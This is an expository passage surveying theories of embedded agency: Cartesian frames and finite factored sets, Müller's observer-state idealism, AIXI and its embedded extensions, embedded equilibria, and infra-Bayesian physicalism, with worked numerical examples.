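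Garrabrant and colleagues also suggest applying the theory to groups. In social choice theory, which studies how to combine individuals' preferences, a group and its members usually rank the same set of alternatives. In frames, a group can have options that none of its members has, and we can ask, by the same standard, whether the group and each member choose well. The researchers have not yet used frames to answer such questions.

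### Recovering time

Although a frame has no clock, Garrabrant recovers an order of events by externalising the agent's choices one after another.

In his example, Yosef and Zoe write a three-digit binary number. Yosef writes the first digit, Zoe the second and Yosef the third, and each can see the digits already written. Zoe has four policies: write 0, write 1, copy the first digit, or write its opposite. Yosef has eight, because he has two choices for the first digit and four ways to make the third depend on Zoe's. His frame therefore has eight rows and four columns. Yosef cannot observe Zoe's digit in this frame, because observing it would require him to be able to make any of his choices depend on it, including his choice of the first digit.

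If we now externalise the first digit, the environment settles the first two digits and Yosef chooses only the third. His policy must pick a third digit for each of the four ways the number can begin, so he has 2⁴ = 16 policies. Every conditional option is now available, so he can observe Zoe's digit. Garrabrant says that an agent can observe something after a given time if it can observe it once we have externalised everything up to that time. He represents a moment by grouping together the possible histories that agree up to that moment.

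Moving to later moments gives a sequence of frames, each a subagent of the one before. Garrabrant proves that the agent never gains control or loses an observation along such a sequence. In Shah's example, a chess player considering her third move no longer controls her first two moves, but she can now observe her opponent's first two.

The sequence keeps all histories as time passes. After Yosef has written 0, his frame still includes what he would have done after writing 1. Garrabrant calls this an updateless view of time and prefers it to one in which each moment eliminates some possible worlds.

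Garrabrant's account of time requires someone to propose the moments, but we can use the matrix to show that a proposed order is wrong. If we externalise Yosef's third digit and leave him the first, he still cannot observe Zoe's digit, because she may be copying a first digit that he has not yet chosen. We can therefore detect that Zoe writes between Yosef's two turns, although the matrix does not label the turns. Garrabrant regarded this treatment as a beginning and thought there were other reasonable ways to define time in frames.

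### Which frames belong to real agents?

Shah points out that a frame takes choice as fundamental, so we cannot apply it directly to deterministic physical laws. If we have already decided to model something as making choices, the theory helps us understand how agency looks from its perspective, but Shah warns against expecting a method for finding agents in a neural network.

Shah illustrates the theory with a deliberately unnatural frame, in which the atmosphere "chooses" whether to trap sunlight and the environment "chooses" whether the ice sheets melt. He thinks we should not model the atmosphere as an agent, but he has to rely on his own judgement for this, because under the theory his frame is as valid as one in which the weather "chooses" between rain and sun.

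Garrabrant wanted to represent agents without assuming a fixed channel of inputs and outputs, and to represent agents that overlap, such as a committee and its members. Overlapping agents are hard to represent in game theory because its players are separate. He was not trying to identify agents or to work out what they will or should do. Judged by his aims, the theory does well. Shah also thinks that nobody had previously given a good formal account of different ways to draw the line around an agent.

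But Garrabrant acknowledges that the theory has no account of how an agent's possibilities change as it reasons, and calls this a major open problem. The gap matters for the robot that reads its own code. A frame starts from a set of possible worlds, and until the robot has worked out what its program returns, it must treat several answers as possible, although all but one are contradictory.

Cartesian frames have rarely been used. Soon after the theory appeared, one reader began to verify its results in a language for computer-checked proofs, and another related frames to his own work on models of the world. Garrabrant moved on to a new theory within months. Nobody seems to have substantially applied or extended Cartesian frames in 2025 or 2026.

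### Finite factored sets

Garrabrant explained the change to Daniel Filan in the interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*. A frame begins with a function from A × E to W, and he had come to think that this function should itself be derived. Writing A × E already assumes that we can vary the agent's choice while holding the environment fixed, and vice versa, so a frame has a system of interventions built into it. He wanted to know what makes two things independently variable.

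His answer, published in 2021, starts with a finite set of possibilities and a way of breaking it into factors, and takes neither belief nor agency as basic. Each factor is a question with exactly one answer for each possibility, and each combination of answers to all the questions picks out exactly one possibility. For example, the 32 strings of five binary digits have five natural factors, one for each digit. Garrabrant was astonished to find that an online encyclopedia of some 300,000 integer sequences did not include the number of ways to factor a set of each size.

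The history of a question is the smallest set of factors that determines its answer. Two questions are orthogonal if their histories share no factors. One question comes no later than another if its history is contained in the other's. For example, the question of whether the first two digits of a string match has a history of two factors, and the question of what the first digit is comes before it.

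We often don't know the right factors in advance, but the theory can help us infer them. Suppose a card shows 0 or 1, printed in green or blue, and call it "grue" if it shows a green 0 or a blue 1. We could describe each card by its number and colour, or by its number and whether it is grue. Either description identifies the card. Suppose also that 80 per cent of cards are blue, whatever their number. Then 80 per cent of the 1s are grue, but only 20 per cent of the 0s, so number is independent of colour but not of grueness. This suggests that number and colour are the factors, and that grueness comes later because its history contains both.

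Pearl's method also infers an order from probabilities, but it starts from variables chosen in advance. Garrabrant thinks that his preferred version of the method also has trouble when one variable is a less detailed copy of another. This matters for agents that model themselves. A Go player's expectation of the game influences her move, which influences the game, and if her expectation depends on how the game will really go, the arrows form a loop. Garrabrant hopes to remove many such loops by distinguishing what happens from the coarse version of it in the agent's model. In his theory, a coarse description never comes later than a more detailed one of the same thing, since any factors that determine the details also determine the coarse description. A program can therefore contain a rough prediction of its own behaviour, though not a complete record of its own computation.

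Garrabrant and Filan discuss the theory's limits. If exactly half the cards are blue, half the 1s and half the 0s are grue, so number and grueness are independent too, and we can no longer tell from the probabilities whether colour or grueness is the factor. Garrabrant assumes that such coincidences do not occur, which is awkward because someone who knows nothing about the colour will naturally give each colour a probability of one half. He suggests adding symmetries to the theory to handle such cases.

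The definitions also fail for infinite sets. For example, we can tell whether an endless string of binary digits contains finitely many 1s without knowing the first digit, or the first million. Any set of digits that is enough to answer this question is still enough after we remove one digit, so there is no smallest such set and the question has no history. At the time of the interview, Garrabrant had not solved this problem, but he thought a solution might have applications in physics, perhaps including a treatment of continuous time.

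Garrabrant expected much of the theory of frames to carry over. A subagent is now something that affects the world only through a larger agent. For example, if a team communicates with outsiders only through one official channel, and we know what it has sent, then learning what a member said in a meeting gives us no further information about the outside world. This definition is symmetric between the member and the world, and it also applies to things nobody would call agents. When Filan asked whether some restriction on what counts as an agent would break the symmetry, Garrabrant said he was trying to avoid making that choice.

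He admitted that factored sets had left him somewhat more confused about how to define an agent. He had thought of agency as a kind of time travel, in which a future meal causes someone to drive to the shop because she foresees it. Factored sets are meant to explain how time really runs, which makes that idea harder to keep. He vaguely hoped to define an agent as a place where two notions of time conflict, as when the meal comes before the drive in her reasoning but after it in physics.

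## Priors over first-person histories: observer states and embedded universal agents

A Cartesian frame lists what an agent could do and what might result, but contains no probabilities. To predict its next observation, an agent needs a prior over its possible histories, preferably one that does not assume a particular physics. Algorithmic probability is the usual candidate. The physicist Markus Müller uses it to describe observers who are not located in any world, while Marcus Hutter and others use it to define ideal agents.

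### Algorithmic probability

Imagine a computer that runs a program written by tossing a fair coin, with heads for 1 and tails for 0. The algorithmic probability of a string x of binary digits is the chance that the computer's output begins with x. A particular program p with ℓ(p) digits comes up with probability 2^−ℓ(p), so

M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p),

where the sum runs over the programs that make the computer print x, whatever it prints afterwards. (Each program counts only as far as the computer has read when it prints the last digit of x.)

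Strings with short descriptions are therefore more probable. If a 500-bit program can print the first million binary digits of π, that string has a probability of at least 2^−500. A record of a thousand coin tosses is far shorter, but a program usually has to list the tosses to print it, so its probability is roughly 2^−1000.

To predict the next digit b after a history x, we divide:

M(b | x) = M(xb) / M(x).

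After n ones in a row, the probability of a zero is usually of the order of 1/n. A program that prints exactly n ones and then a zero has to specify n, which takes about log₂ n digits, and 2^−log₂ n is 1/n. Ray Solomonoff introduced this method of prediction, now called Solomonoff induction. If a computable process generates the digits, even a random one, then with probability one the predictions get arbitrarily close to the true probabilities as the history grows.

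No program can calculate M exactly, because there is no general way to tell whether a program that has printed nothing so far will print something later. M also depends on the choice of universal computer, but any universal computer can simulate any other using a translation program, so changing computers multiplies M(x) by a factor that stays within fixed limits, however long x is. These limits may be very wide, so the choice matters for short histories, but it becomes unimportant as they grow longer.

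### Müller's observer states

Solomonoff induction tells someone what to expect. Müller (2019), in *Law without law*, turned it into a law of nature. His basic items are observer states, each of which contains all the information in an observer at one moment, including unconscious memories. He represents them by finite strings of binary digits. An observer in state x will next be in state x0 or x1, and the chance of each is

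P(b | x),

where P is M adjusted so that the two chances add up to one. The theory has no external world, no clock and no physical law beyond this one. It does not take observers as basic either, since an observer is only a convenient name for a succession of states.

P is an objective chance and does not represent anyone's beliefs. In Müller's example, an insect crawling over the edge of a table has a high chance of falling next because its nervous system contains traces of the edge, even though it holds no beliefs about falling.

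The postulate defines P using a universal computer but does not specify which one. By choosing the computer suitably, we can give the next digit almost any probability. Müller counts as predictions only those results that hold for every choice of computer, provided we keep the same one throughout. He concludes that nature does not determine exact numerical chances, and compares this to quantum theory giving up the idea that nature determines every outcome. Under this restriction, the theory predicts little about a single step and makes definite claims only about long histories.

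His simplest theorem says that regularities tend to persist. Take any yes-or-no test that a program can apply to an observer state, and suppose that whenever the answer is yes, at least one of the two possible next states would also give yes. If the answer has been yes n times running, the chance of another yes approaches one as n grows. The proof is short:

1. Some program can generate an endless string that passes the test at every step, by always picking a next digit that passes.
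2. Because a program can generate this string, P gives every beginning of it a probability of at least some fixed number c above zero.
3. The chance of passing the first n tests therefore never falls below c, however large n is.
4. That chance is a product of n conditional chances. For the product to stay above c, the chances of failure at each step, given success so far, must add up to no more than ln(1/c).

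If c is 1/1000, for instance, they add up to at most 6.9 over an endless history, so they must eventually become very small.

The theorem does not determine which regularity an observer should bet on. "The last digit is 1" and "the last digit is 1 until step N and 0 afterwards" have both held without exception at step N, but they imply different digits at the next step. This is Nelson Goodman's riddle of induction, from which Garrabrant borrowed the word "grue" for his cards. Müller answers that the first regularity is simpler, so its c is larger and it stabilizes sooner. This is reasonable for large N, but for small N the second regularity could be simpler on a different computer.

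### How an apparent world emerges

Physical laws are usually more than a list of regularities, because they fit together and often give only probabilities. Müller's main theorem covers laws of this kind. Let μ be any computable probabilistic process, and let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program that makes the computer generate it. Then with probability at least

2^−K(μ),

the chances in the observer's history will converge to those of μ.

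An observer in such a history can predict well by imagining the computation that generates μ. This computation has its own memory, follows simple rules, takes in random digits and prints the observer's states as a small part of its work. If the observer calculates backwards, it reaches earlier, simpler stages and finally a simple starting point. Müller thinks that this is what we mean by an external world with probabilistic laws and a Big Bang. He does not claim that a computer is running somewhere. On his view, a brick is part of a model that successfully predicts pain when the brick hits your head, and the pain comes from the chances in P.

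The theorem is weaker than this description may suggest. If describing a world's laws and the observer's place in it takes 1,000 binary digits, the theorem guarantees only that the probability of converging to that world is at least 2^−1000. This minimum is higher for simpler worlds, but it is only a minimum. Müller does not know whether the chances converge to some computable process with probability one, though he assumes they do when he draws conclusions about physics. He has shown that an apparent world can emerge without being assumed, and has given some reason to expect a simple one, but he has not shown that an observer should expect a world like ours.

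If there is a second observer, we can ask whether the two share a world. Suppose Alice sees Bob in her apparent world. Her world gives probabilities for how the information in Bob's brain will change, and Müller's postulate gives probabilities for what an observer in Bob's state will experience next. The postulate doesn't require the two sets of probabilities to be equal. Müller proves that they converge as Bob's state grows, if Bob survives indefinitely in Alice's world and never forgets anything. Once they are close, if Alice expects to see Bob watch the sun rise, Bob can expect to see it rise too.

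The two can still differ when Bob's state contains too little information, or when something interferes with his world. In *Algorithmic idealism*, Müller (2024) imagines someone who runs a simulation containing a creature called Charlie and inserts a giant pink rabbit next to her house. The simulated Charlie will react with surprise. But inserting the rabbit did not change Charlie's state, and the chances determined by that state still favour a future in which no rabbit appears. Müller calls the figure left in the simulation a probabilistic changeling. It may be conscious and may remember being Charlie, but it is a very unlikely continuation of her. By the same reasoning, switching off a closed simulation does not end the lives of those inside it.

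These consequences are hard to believe, but they follow from how the theory treats embedding. In Müller's theory, the agent is never part of the world it reasons about. Its state may have many copies in many worlds, and the observer is the pattern they share. Müller applies this to Boltzmann brains, which random fluctuations assemble complete with false memories. In some cosmological models they vastly outnumber evolved brains, which seems to suggest that you are probably one. Müller argues that you are neither kind of brain, and that your next experience will most likely be ordinary because induction favours it, however many copies there are.

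The 2024 account presents these ideas as a general framework called "algorithmic idealism". It postulates that self states (the new name for observer states) are basic, and that some universal method of induction determines the chance of the next one. The 2019 theory is one version of this framework. Müller regards that version as provisional, mainly because its states only ever grow, so an observer in it can never forget anything. Sienicki (2024), in *Algorithmic Idealism I*, distinguishes the theorems of this version from the claims about simulations and duplicates, which go beyond them. He adds that Solomonoff's theorem does not show that the physical world is computable.

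### Whose chances are they?

One criticism is that Müller's theory is really a third-person description. *Embodied observations from an intrinsic perspective can entail quantum dynamics* (2020) compares his observer to Wigner's friend, a physicist in a sealed laboratory whom a second physicist, Wigner, describes from outside. According to this criticism, Müller describes the friend as Wigner would but leaves Wigner out. The criticism is at least partly right, because Müller's law assigns chances to every possible state without singling one out as mine. He also says that an outsider with a complete description of someone's state could use the law to predict that person's future, whereas the person usually knows only part of her own state. But the law is not a third-person description in the ordinary sense, because it does not describe a whole world.

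In *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026), the philosopher Kelvin McQueen raises a related objection, and Müller replies. McQueen asks what the chances in Müller's theory are chances of. If a lasting self jumps from state to state, there is a definite number of selves, and when surgeons divide a brain and both halves live on, the self must go with one half and leave the other without a self. If there is no lasting self, all the possible next states exist equally as abstract strings, and nothing makes one of them the successor of the present state. People who believe in an external world can appeal to continuity in space and time to connect the states, but Müller cannot.

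Müller accepts that there is no self and thinks that the chances do not need one. Physicists use quantum probabilities successfully without agreeing on what they mean, and he thinks he can use his chances in the same way. If someone duplicates Alice repeatedly, all the resulting people are conscious and remember being her. She can use the chances to form expectations, although no outsider could later establish which outcome "happened". The comparison with quantum theory helps him less than he suggests, because the meaning of a probability matters more when nobody can test it. Physicists can check quantum probabilities against public records of repeated experiments, but the chances that set Müller's theory apart from ordinary physics leave no such records.

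McQueen also doubts Müller's treatment of Boltzmann brains. If an insect's state contains traces of the table's edge, a Boltzmann brain's state might contain traces of the chaos around it, and its disintegration would then be predictable. Müller replies that almost all such brains are statistically independent of their surroundings, so what comes next cannot be compressed and has a low probability. This is a good answer for typical Boltzmann brains. But McQueen's atypical states also exist in the theory, and an observer who is aware of only part of her state cannot rule out being in one.

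### What actions add

Müller's theory is observer-first more than agent-first, because his observers don't act. He says the theory could include actions but that they have no fundamental importance in it. We could let some digits of a state record what the observer does. The law would then assign a probability to each act, just as it does to rain, but nothing in the theory would correspond to choosing. An observer who had always turned left would probably turn left again.

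A theory of observation succeeds if it gives the right probabilities to what happens. To choose, an agent also needs to know what would follow from acts it will not perform, and a prior over histories does not automatically contain this information. Pearl's two systems gave the same probabilities to everything observable, yet setting X affected Y in only one of them. So if we add actions to a history, we also have to decide whether an agent should treat its own act as evidence about the rest of the world or as an intervention on it. Actions also let an agent run experiments. Taylor's agent could test a law by dropping an object from a height of its choice, but Müller's observer can only use the observations it happens to receive.

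### AIXI's decision rule

Hutter's AIXI combines algorithmic probability with choice. At each step k, the agent takes an action aₖ and then receives a percept eₖ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₖ. If its life ends at step m, it chooses the action

aₖ = arg max_aₖ Σ_eₖ … max_aₘ Σ_eₘ (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ_q 2^−ℓ(q),

where the last sum runs over every program q that, when given the actions a₁ … aₘ, prints the percepts e₁ … eₘ.

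That last sum is algorithmic probability again, except that the programs now read the agent's actions as input. Each program is a hypothesis about the environment, and shorter programs have more weight. The rest of the rule describes how AIXI plans. It adds up the rewards for each possible course of events, averages over the percepts it might receive, and assumes that it will choose the best action at every later step.

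The programs q build in the assumption that the agent is outside its environment. They read actions and print percepts but never print actions, so no hypothesis explains why the agent acts as it does. The weight of a program depends only on its length, and choosing an action never makes one environment more likely than another. None of the programs can contain AIXI itself, because every program is computable and AIXI is not. AIXI can represent an opponent who reads its action and copies it, since a program could do that, but it cannot represent an opponent whose action matches because both of them run the same code.

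### A prior over actions and percepts together

The obvious repair is to use programs that print the whole history, including the actions. To evaluate an action, the agent supposes that it comes next in the history and works out which percepts are then likely. The agent therefore has to predict its own behaviour, which Levi thought a deliberating agent could not do. Its actions also become evidence about which program is running.

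That can mislead the agent. Suppose it considers two universes with the following properties:

| | Ordinary universe | Lucky universe |
|---|---|---|
| **Prior probability** | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| **Chance that the agent goes right** | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| **Reward for going left** | 10 | 10 |
| **Reward for going right** | 5 | 20 |

An agent like AIXI, which does not treat its act as evidence, values going right at 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 20, or 6.5, and goes left. But if the agent treats its act as evidence, going right raises the probability that it is in the lucky universe to 0.099 / (0.099 + 0.009), or about 0.92. Going right then seems to be worth 18.75, so the agent goes right, and it gets 5 if it is in the ordinary universe. Demski made the same objection to Taylor with his series of exceptional selves.

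Learning is also harder. Solomonoff's theorem guarantees good predictions only if a computable process generates the history. An agent that chooses its actions by consulting M is not computable, so the history it helps produce need not meet this condition, and the agent may never learn to predict itself. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Cole Wyeth and Hutter studied a joint version of AIXI, which treats actions and percepts as a single sequence drawn from the universal prior. They formalized failures that people commonly attribute to AIXI as a model of an embedded agent and proved that they occur.

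*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which Hutter co-authored, develops the joint approach further. The agent's hypotheses are called universes, and each describes how the agent and its surroundings evolve together, including how the agent learns. The agent updates its beliefs on both its actions and its percepts, and plans with the resulting predictions. These predictions converge to the truth if the agent's hypotheses include the actual universe, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth.

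The condition is hard to meet, because the actual universe contains an agent whose behaviour depends on its beliefs about all the universes on the list. The proposed solution relies on a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about the probable output of programs that may themselves consult it. When either definite answer would prove false, the oracle answers at random. In Taylor's example, an agent always does the opposite of what a fast computer predicts, so the computer can find no true prediction. A reflective oracle can handle such an agent by making its two possible acts equally likely. Agents can then predict one another without contradiction. But nobody could build a reflective oracle, so the result describes an ideal for embedded agents and does not explain how a finite one could reason.

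### Why the prior expects other agents to be similar

A prior that favours short programs also favours universes in which agents resemble one another. Suppose one agent's policy takes 1,000 bits to describe. Describing the policies of two unrelated agents takes about 2,000 bits, while describing two copies takes 1,000 bits plus a short instruction to reuse the policy. If that instruction takes 20 bits, the universe with copies starts with 2^980 times as much weight. Partial similarities also shorten the program. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that under such a prior an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment, and vice versa.

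Real agents are often similar for ordinary reasons. Several AI systems may come from the same base model, organisms share genes, and unrelated agents may find the same solution to a similar problem. An agent with this prior can therefore use what it knows about itself to predict others. Like an evidential decision theorist, it can treat its own decision as evidence about theirs. However, the theorem does not imply that the similarity is large, and the twin prisoner's dilemma shows how much similarity cooperation requires.

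With the payoffs used earlier, an evidential reasoner's expected payoff is 3q from cooperating and 5 − 4q from defecting, where q is the probability that the other player's act matches hers. She therefore cooperates when q is above 5/7. Suppose she gives weight w to universes in which the other player runs the same program as her and the rest to universes in which the other player tosses a coin, and that her own act gives no evidence about which kind of universe she is in. Then q = w + (1 − w)/2, which is above 5/7 when w is above 3/7. So she will cooperate even if she thinks it slightly more likely than not that the other player is tossing a coin.

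The figure of 5/7 assumes that a match is equally likely whichever act she takes. If unrelated players always defect instead of tossing a coin, cooperation is worth 3w and defection is worth 1, so she should cooperate whenever w is above 1/3. If unrelated players always cooperate, cooperation is worth 3 and defection is worth 5 − 4w, so she should cooperate whenever w is above 1/2. She needs the least similarity when unrelated players always defect, because she then has less to gain by defecting.

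### Embedded equilibria

Game theory's standard solution is the Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing her action while the others keep theirs fixed. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect. Holding the other player's action fixed makes sense if the players are independent, but it leaves out what each player's choice reveals about another player who reasons the same way.

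*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* therefore introduces two other kinds of equilibrium. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each player's policy is best according to her own beliefs about the universe, including herself and how her choices correlate with those of others. In an embedded equilibrium, each player's policy is best given how similar the players really are. If two players match with a probability above 5/7 and know it, both can cooperate without either having a reason to change.

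The main convergence result is that agents of this type, if their beliefs contain a grain of truth, come arbitrarily close to playing a subjective embedded equilibrium. This guarantee is limited, because such an equilibrium can rest on false beliefs that the agents never test. Suppose two copies both defect, and each believes that the other would defect even if she herself cooperated. Each is doing the best she can given her beliefs, and neither will see anything that contradicts them, because neither ever cooperates. They are in a subjective embedded equilibrium and get 1 each, although they are in fact similar enough to justify cooperating, which would get them 3 each.

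Observation corrects an agent's beliefs about the policy it follows, but what it expects from other policies depends largely on its prior. Demski's five-and-ten agent had the same difficulty, and the joint prior does not remove it. The joint prior does give the agent a principled starting point, because it already favours universes with similar players. Whether it favours them strongly enough depends on the details of the game and on the computer that defines the prior.

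As in AIXI, actions and percepts are basic here, since every hypothesis must predict a sequence that already marks certain digits as the agent's actions. The agent is now part of the universe, but the description still gives its history a special place, which Vanessa Kosoy's physicalist hypotheses avoid.

### Agents simulated by their environment

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, start from the environment instead. They assume a world made of many small parts, which all change according to the same rule and depend only on their neighbours. The world must also be able to carry out any computation. Their example is the Game of Life, where each cell's next colour depends only on the cell and its eight neighbours, yet the grid can simulate any computer.

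An agent is then a finite region of this world in which some cells serve as input, some as output, and others hold the agent's internal state. At each step, one function determines the output from the input and the internal state, and another determines the next internal state. The rules of the world carry out both functions, so nothing acts on the world from outside.

Lewandowski and colleagues prove that a region is equivalent to an agent following a policy in a partly observable environment if the surroundings can influence the region's internal state only through its input cells. They derive Alexei's screen and controller from a description that contained neither. This is a gain for the physics-first side, since AIXI has to assume the same boundary. But someone still has to choose which cells make up the agent, and a deterministic rule allows only one output for each input and internal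 state. In such a world, the robot that read its own code would find that it does X, and would find no sign that Y had been possible.

This kind of agent is also always smaller than its world. A region of 100 black-or-white cells has at most 2^100 internal states, while the grid has infinitely many. AIXI has no such limit, because it can weigh every computable environment at once. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that an embedded agent should keep learning instead of settling on a final policy, and they propose a goal, "interactivity", under which an agent should never stop learning. An agent scores highly if its future behaviour is complex on its own but predictable from its past.

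They measured this in practice by how much continued learning reduced an agent's prediction errors, compared with a version of the agent that had stopped learning. Deep nonlinear networks struggled to keep their scores up, while deep linear networks, which are mathematically simpler, did better as they grew. An agent of this kind cannot store a list of all possible universes, so it could use algorithmic probability only as a standard to approximate.

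## Infra-Bayesian physicalism: the physical world as an agent's hypothesis

Unlike physicists' theories, a universal agent's hypotheses single out its own actions. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021) lets an agent use hypotheses that describe the universe from no particular point of view, and then work out where it is in that universe. Each description is still some agent's hypothesis, so the theory is partly agent-first and partly physics-first.

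### The cost of translating physics into observations

An agent with a fixed channel, such as AIXI, cannot use the laws of physics alone as a hypothesis, because the laws describe fields or particles and the agent has to predict pixels. It also needs bridge rules, which translate fields into pixel values and motor commands back into fields. The agent favours short programs because physical laws are simple, but the program it needs is not short, because it must include the bridge rules. Kosoy and Appel think these rules probably take more digits to write down than the laws do.

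Kosoy explained to Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* that this has strange effects. Suppose someone throws a towel over the agent's camera and every pixel goes black. The hypothesis "physics is as usual until every pixel goes black, and then a constant of nature changes" is only slightly longer than "physics is as usual", because the agent's hypotheses already mention pixels. If they described the universe without mentioning pixels, the same exception would be very long, because it would have to pick out one camera from all the matter there is. An agent like AIXI also cannot favour the theory of evolution for explaining how the agent came to exist, because all its hypotheses take its existence for granted.

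Long bridge rules also make the agent easy to deceive. Suppose beings in another universe simulate the agent's surroundings and write its percepts into something easy to describe, such as the spins of electrons. If this shortens the description by 100 bits, the hypothesis that the agent is in their simulation gains a factor of 2^100 in prior probability relative to the true one, and the simulators can then control what the agent expects. Kosoy admits this sounds absurd, but finds it more convincing the more she thinks about it.

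Kosoy and Appel argue that a thousand extra digits can matter, even though Solomonoff induction makes up for them after a moderate number of mistakes, because practical learning can be much slower. For example, an agent that has to find a password of n binary digits by trial and error needs time that grows like 2^n, although the password takes only n digits to describe.

### Sets of probability distributions

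Even without bridge rules, none of the agent's hypotheses is likely to be exactly true, because an agent inside the universe cannot hold a complete description of it. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives an example of how badly a learner can do when all its hypotheses are false. The learner assumes that a coin has a fixed bias and initially considers every bias equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, it gives the next head a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). But the tosses come in runs of 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on. After the 4 heads, the learner gives heads a probability of 6/9, and 8 tails follow. It then gives tails a probability of 11/17, and 16 heads follow. From then on, at the end of each run it gives a probability of about 2/3 to the result that just occurred, but the next run is twice as long and contains only the other result.

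Ignorance about one part of the world can also keep an agent from learning about another. For example, an agent may have a correct hypothesis about the even-numbered digits of a sequence but none about the odd ones. If it updates on the whole sequence, it may fail to learn the truth about the even digits.

Infra-Bayesianism, the theory of learning that Kosoy and Appel build on, replaces the single probability distribution with a set of them. The agent can have a definite hypothesis about the even digits and include every possible distribution for the odd ones. It judges each policy by its worst case, the largest expected loss under any distribution in the set, and chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case loss. If the true distribution is in the set, the agent's expected loss will be no higher than this worst case.

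This makes a difference when someone can predict the agent. Suppose two questions are each equally likely to have the answer yes or no. A predictor chooses which one to ask and offers a bet that pays $1.10 for a correct answer and costs $1 for a wrong one. Bob has a single distribution and assumes his answer does not affect which answer is correct. He values the bet at 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1, or 5 cents, and accepts. But both his answers would be correct only a quarter of the time, and the rest of the time the predictor can ask a question he gets wrong. His true expectation is 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1, a loss of 47.5 cents. Ingrid's set includes distributions in which the predictor picks a question she will get wrong, so her worst case is a loss, and she refuses the bet. Averaging over her set would not help, because the average is a single distribution like Bob's.

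Researchers also study this way of deciding for its own sake. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal et al., 2026) reports that infra-Bayesian agents do better than ordinary reinforcement learning agents in the worst case.

### A joint belief about physics and computation

A physicalist hypothesis is a set of probability distributions over pairs of an output table and a possible history of the physical universe. The possible histories form a set Φ, which can differ between hypotheses. They can be histories of cells in a grid, of particles or of quantum fields. The output tables form a set Γ, which is the same for every hypothesis. Each table lists a result for every program, and most tables contain mistakes, such as 16 for a program that multiplies 7 by 9. Programs that never halt also have entries, which is harmless because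 nothing could ever show those entries to be wrong.

The agent needs pairs because its beliefs about programs and about physics depend on each other. Someone who runs a program on a reliable computer may not know what number the program will return, but she knows that the screen will show that number. Nothing in Φ has to be labeled "agent", and a hypothesis can describe a universe that contains no agents.

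### Which programs the universe runs

The bridge transform takes a physicalist hypothesis and determines which programs the universe is running. Kosoy's informal criterion is that the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program returned something else.

The smallest example in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* has one program, which returns 0 or 1. Let the physical world consist of a lamp, and suppose the agent has no opinion about the output, so that its set includes every probability for it. Here are three hypotheses about the lamp:

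| | Chance that the lamp is on if the output is 0 | Chance that the lamp is on if the output is 1 | Least probability that the program runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The lamp shows the output** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **The lamp ignores the output** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **The lamp partly depends on the output** | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

To get the last column, the transform adds a third item to each pair: the set α of output tables that the physical facts leave possible. With only one program, a table is just a 0 or a 1. If α is {1}, the physical facts settle the output, so the program is running. If α is {0, 1}, they do not, and it is not running. The transform admits a probability distribution over triples (y, α, x), where y is the true table and x the physical history, if it passes two tests:

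1. In every triple, y belongs to α.
2. Choose any rule for replacing tables with tables and apply it to y in every triple. Delete the triples whose new table is not in α, and then ignore α. Whatever remains must belong to the original hypothesis.

Deleting triples can leave probabilities that add up to less than one, so Kosoy and Appel allow such probabilities in their sets. The second test lets us change the mathematics in any way that doesn't alter what the physical facts determine.

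Suppose the lamp shows the output. The triple (1, {0, 1}, on), in which the program is not running, fails because swapping 0 and 1 gives an output of 0 with the lamp on, which the hypothesis excludes. In the triple (1, {1}, on), the program is running. The same swap gives an output of 0, which is not in {1}, so we delete the swapped triple, which leaves no conflict with the hypothesis. Leaving the 1 alone gives an output of 1 with the lamp on, which the hypothesis allows, so this triple passes and the program is running.

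In the third row of the table, we can split the lamp's behaviour into three cases. With probability 0.3 it is on whatever the output, with probability 0.1 it is off whatever the output, and with probability 0.6 it matches the output. The program has no effect on the lamp in the first two cases. Kosoy and Appel prove that the probability that the program is not running is at most the overlap between the lamp's two distributions, which here is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4.

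This is only an upper limit. Even when the lamp doesn't depend on the output, the transform admits triples in which the program is running, because the swap deletes those triples. The transform can therefore establish that a program is running, but never that it isn't. Kosoy defends this by pointing out that any description of the universe may leave out finer details in which the program might be running.

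The example also shows why the agent needs a set of distributions. Suppose it had a single distribution that gave each output a probability of one half. If the program were not running, we could change every 1 to a 0 without deleting anything, and the output 0 would be more probable than the hypothesis allows. Every case in which the program was not running would fail the second test, so the universe would count as running every program.

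The agent must also apply the transform before it combines its hypotheses. Suppose it is unsure whether the lamp shows the output or the opposite of the output. The program is running under both hypotheses, but in an even mixture of them, the lamp can be on half the time for each output, so the program seems irrelevant. Kosoy and Appel therefore transform each hypothesis separately and weight the results by the agent's probabilities.

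### How the agent finds itself

The agent's own code, G, takes a history of actions and observations and returns an action. G applied to a particular history is also a program, so the agent can ask whether the universe runs it.

In Kosoy's example, an agent wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It supposes first that its program G would raise the left hand after seeing red, and then that G would raise the right. If the physical world differs between the two cases under the hypothesis, the universe runs G with a red room as input, so the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see one. Nobody has to specify beforehand which object is the camera. Taylor counts an agent as effectively running on a computer if their inputs and outputs match, whereas Kosoy requires only that the world, according to the hypothesis, depend on what G returns.

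The agent has to know its own code. A program can obtain its code by quining, a standard trick for making a program construct its own text. People do not know their own code, but Kosoy suggests that a person could follow a procedure that obtains its own code.

Kosoy and Appel still fix the list of possible actions and observations in advance, because G needs inputs and outputs of some form. The agent discovers where its channel connects to the world, but the distinction between observing and acting is assumed from the start.

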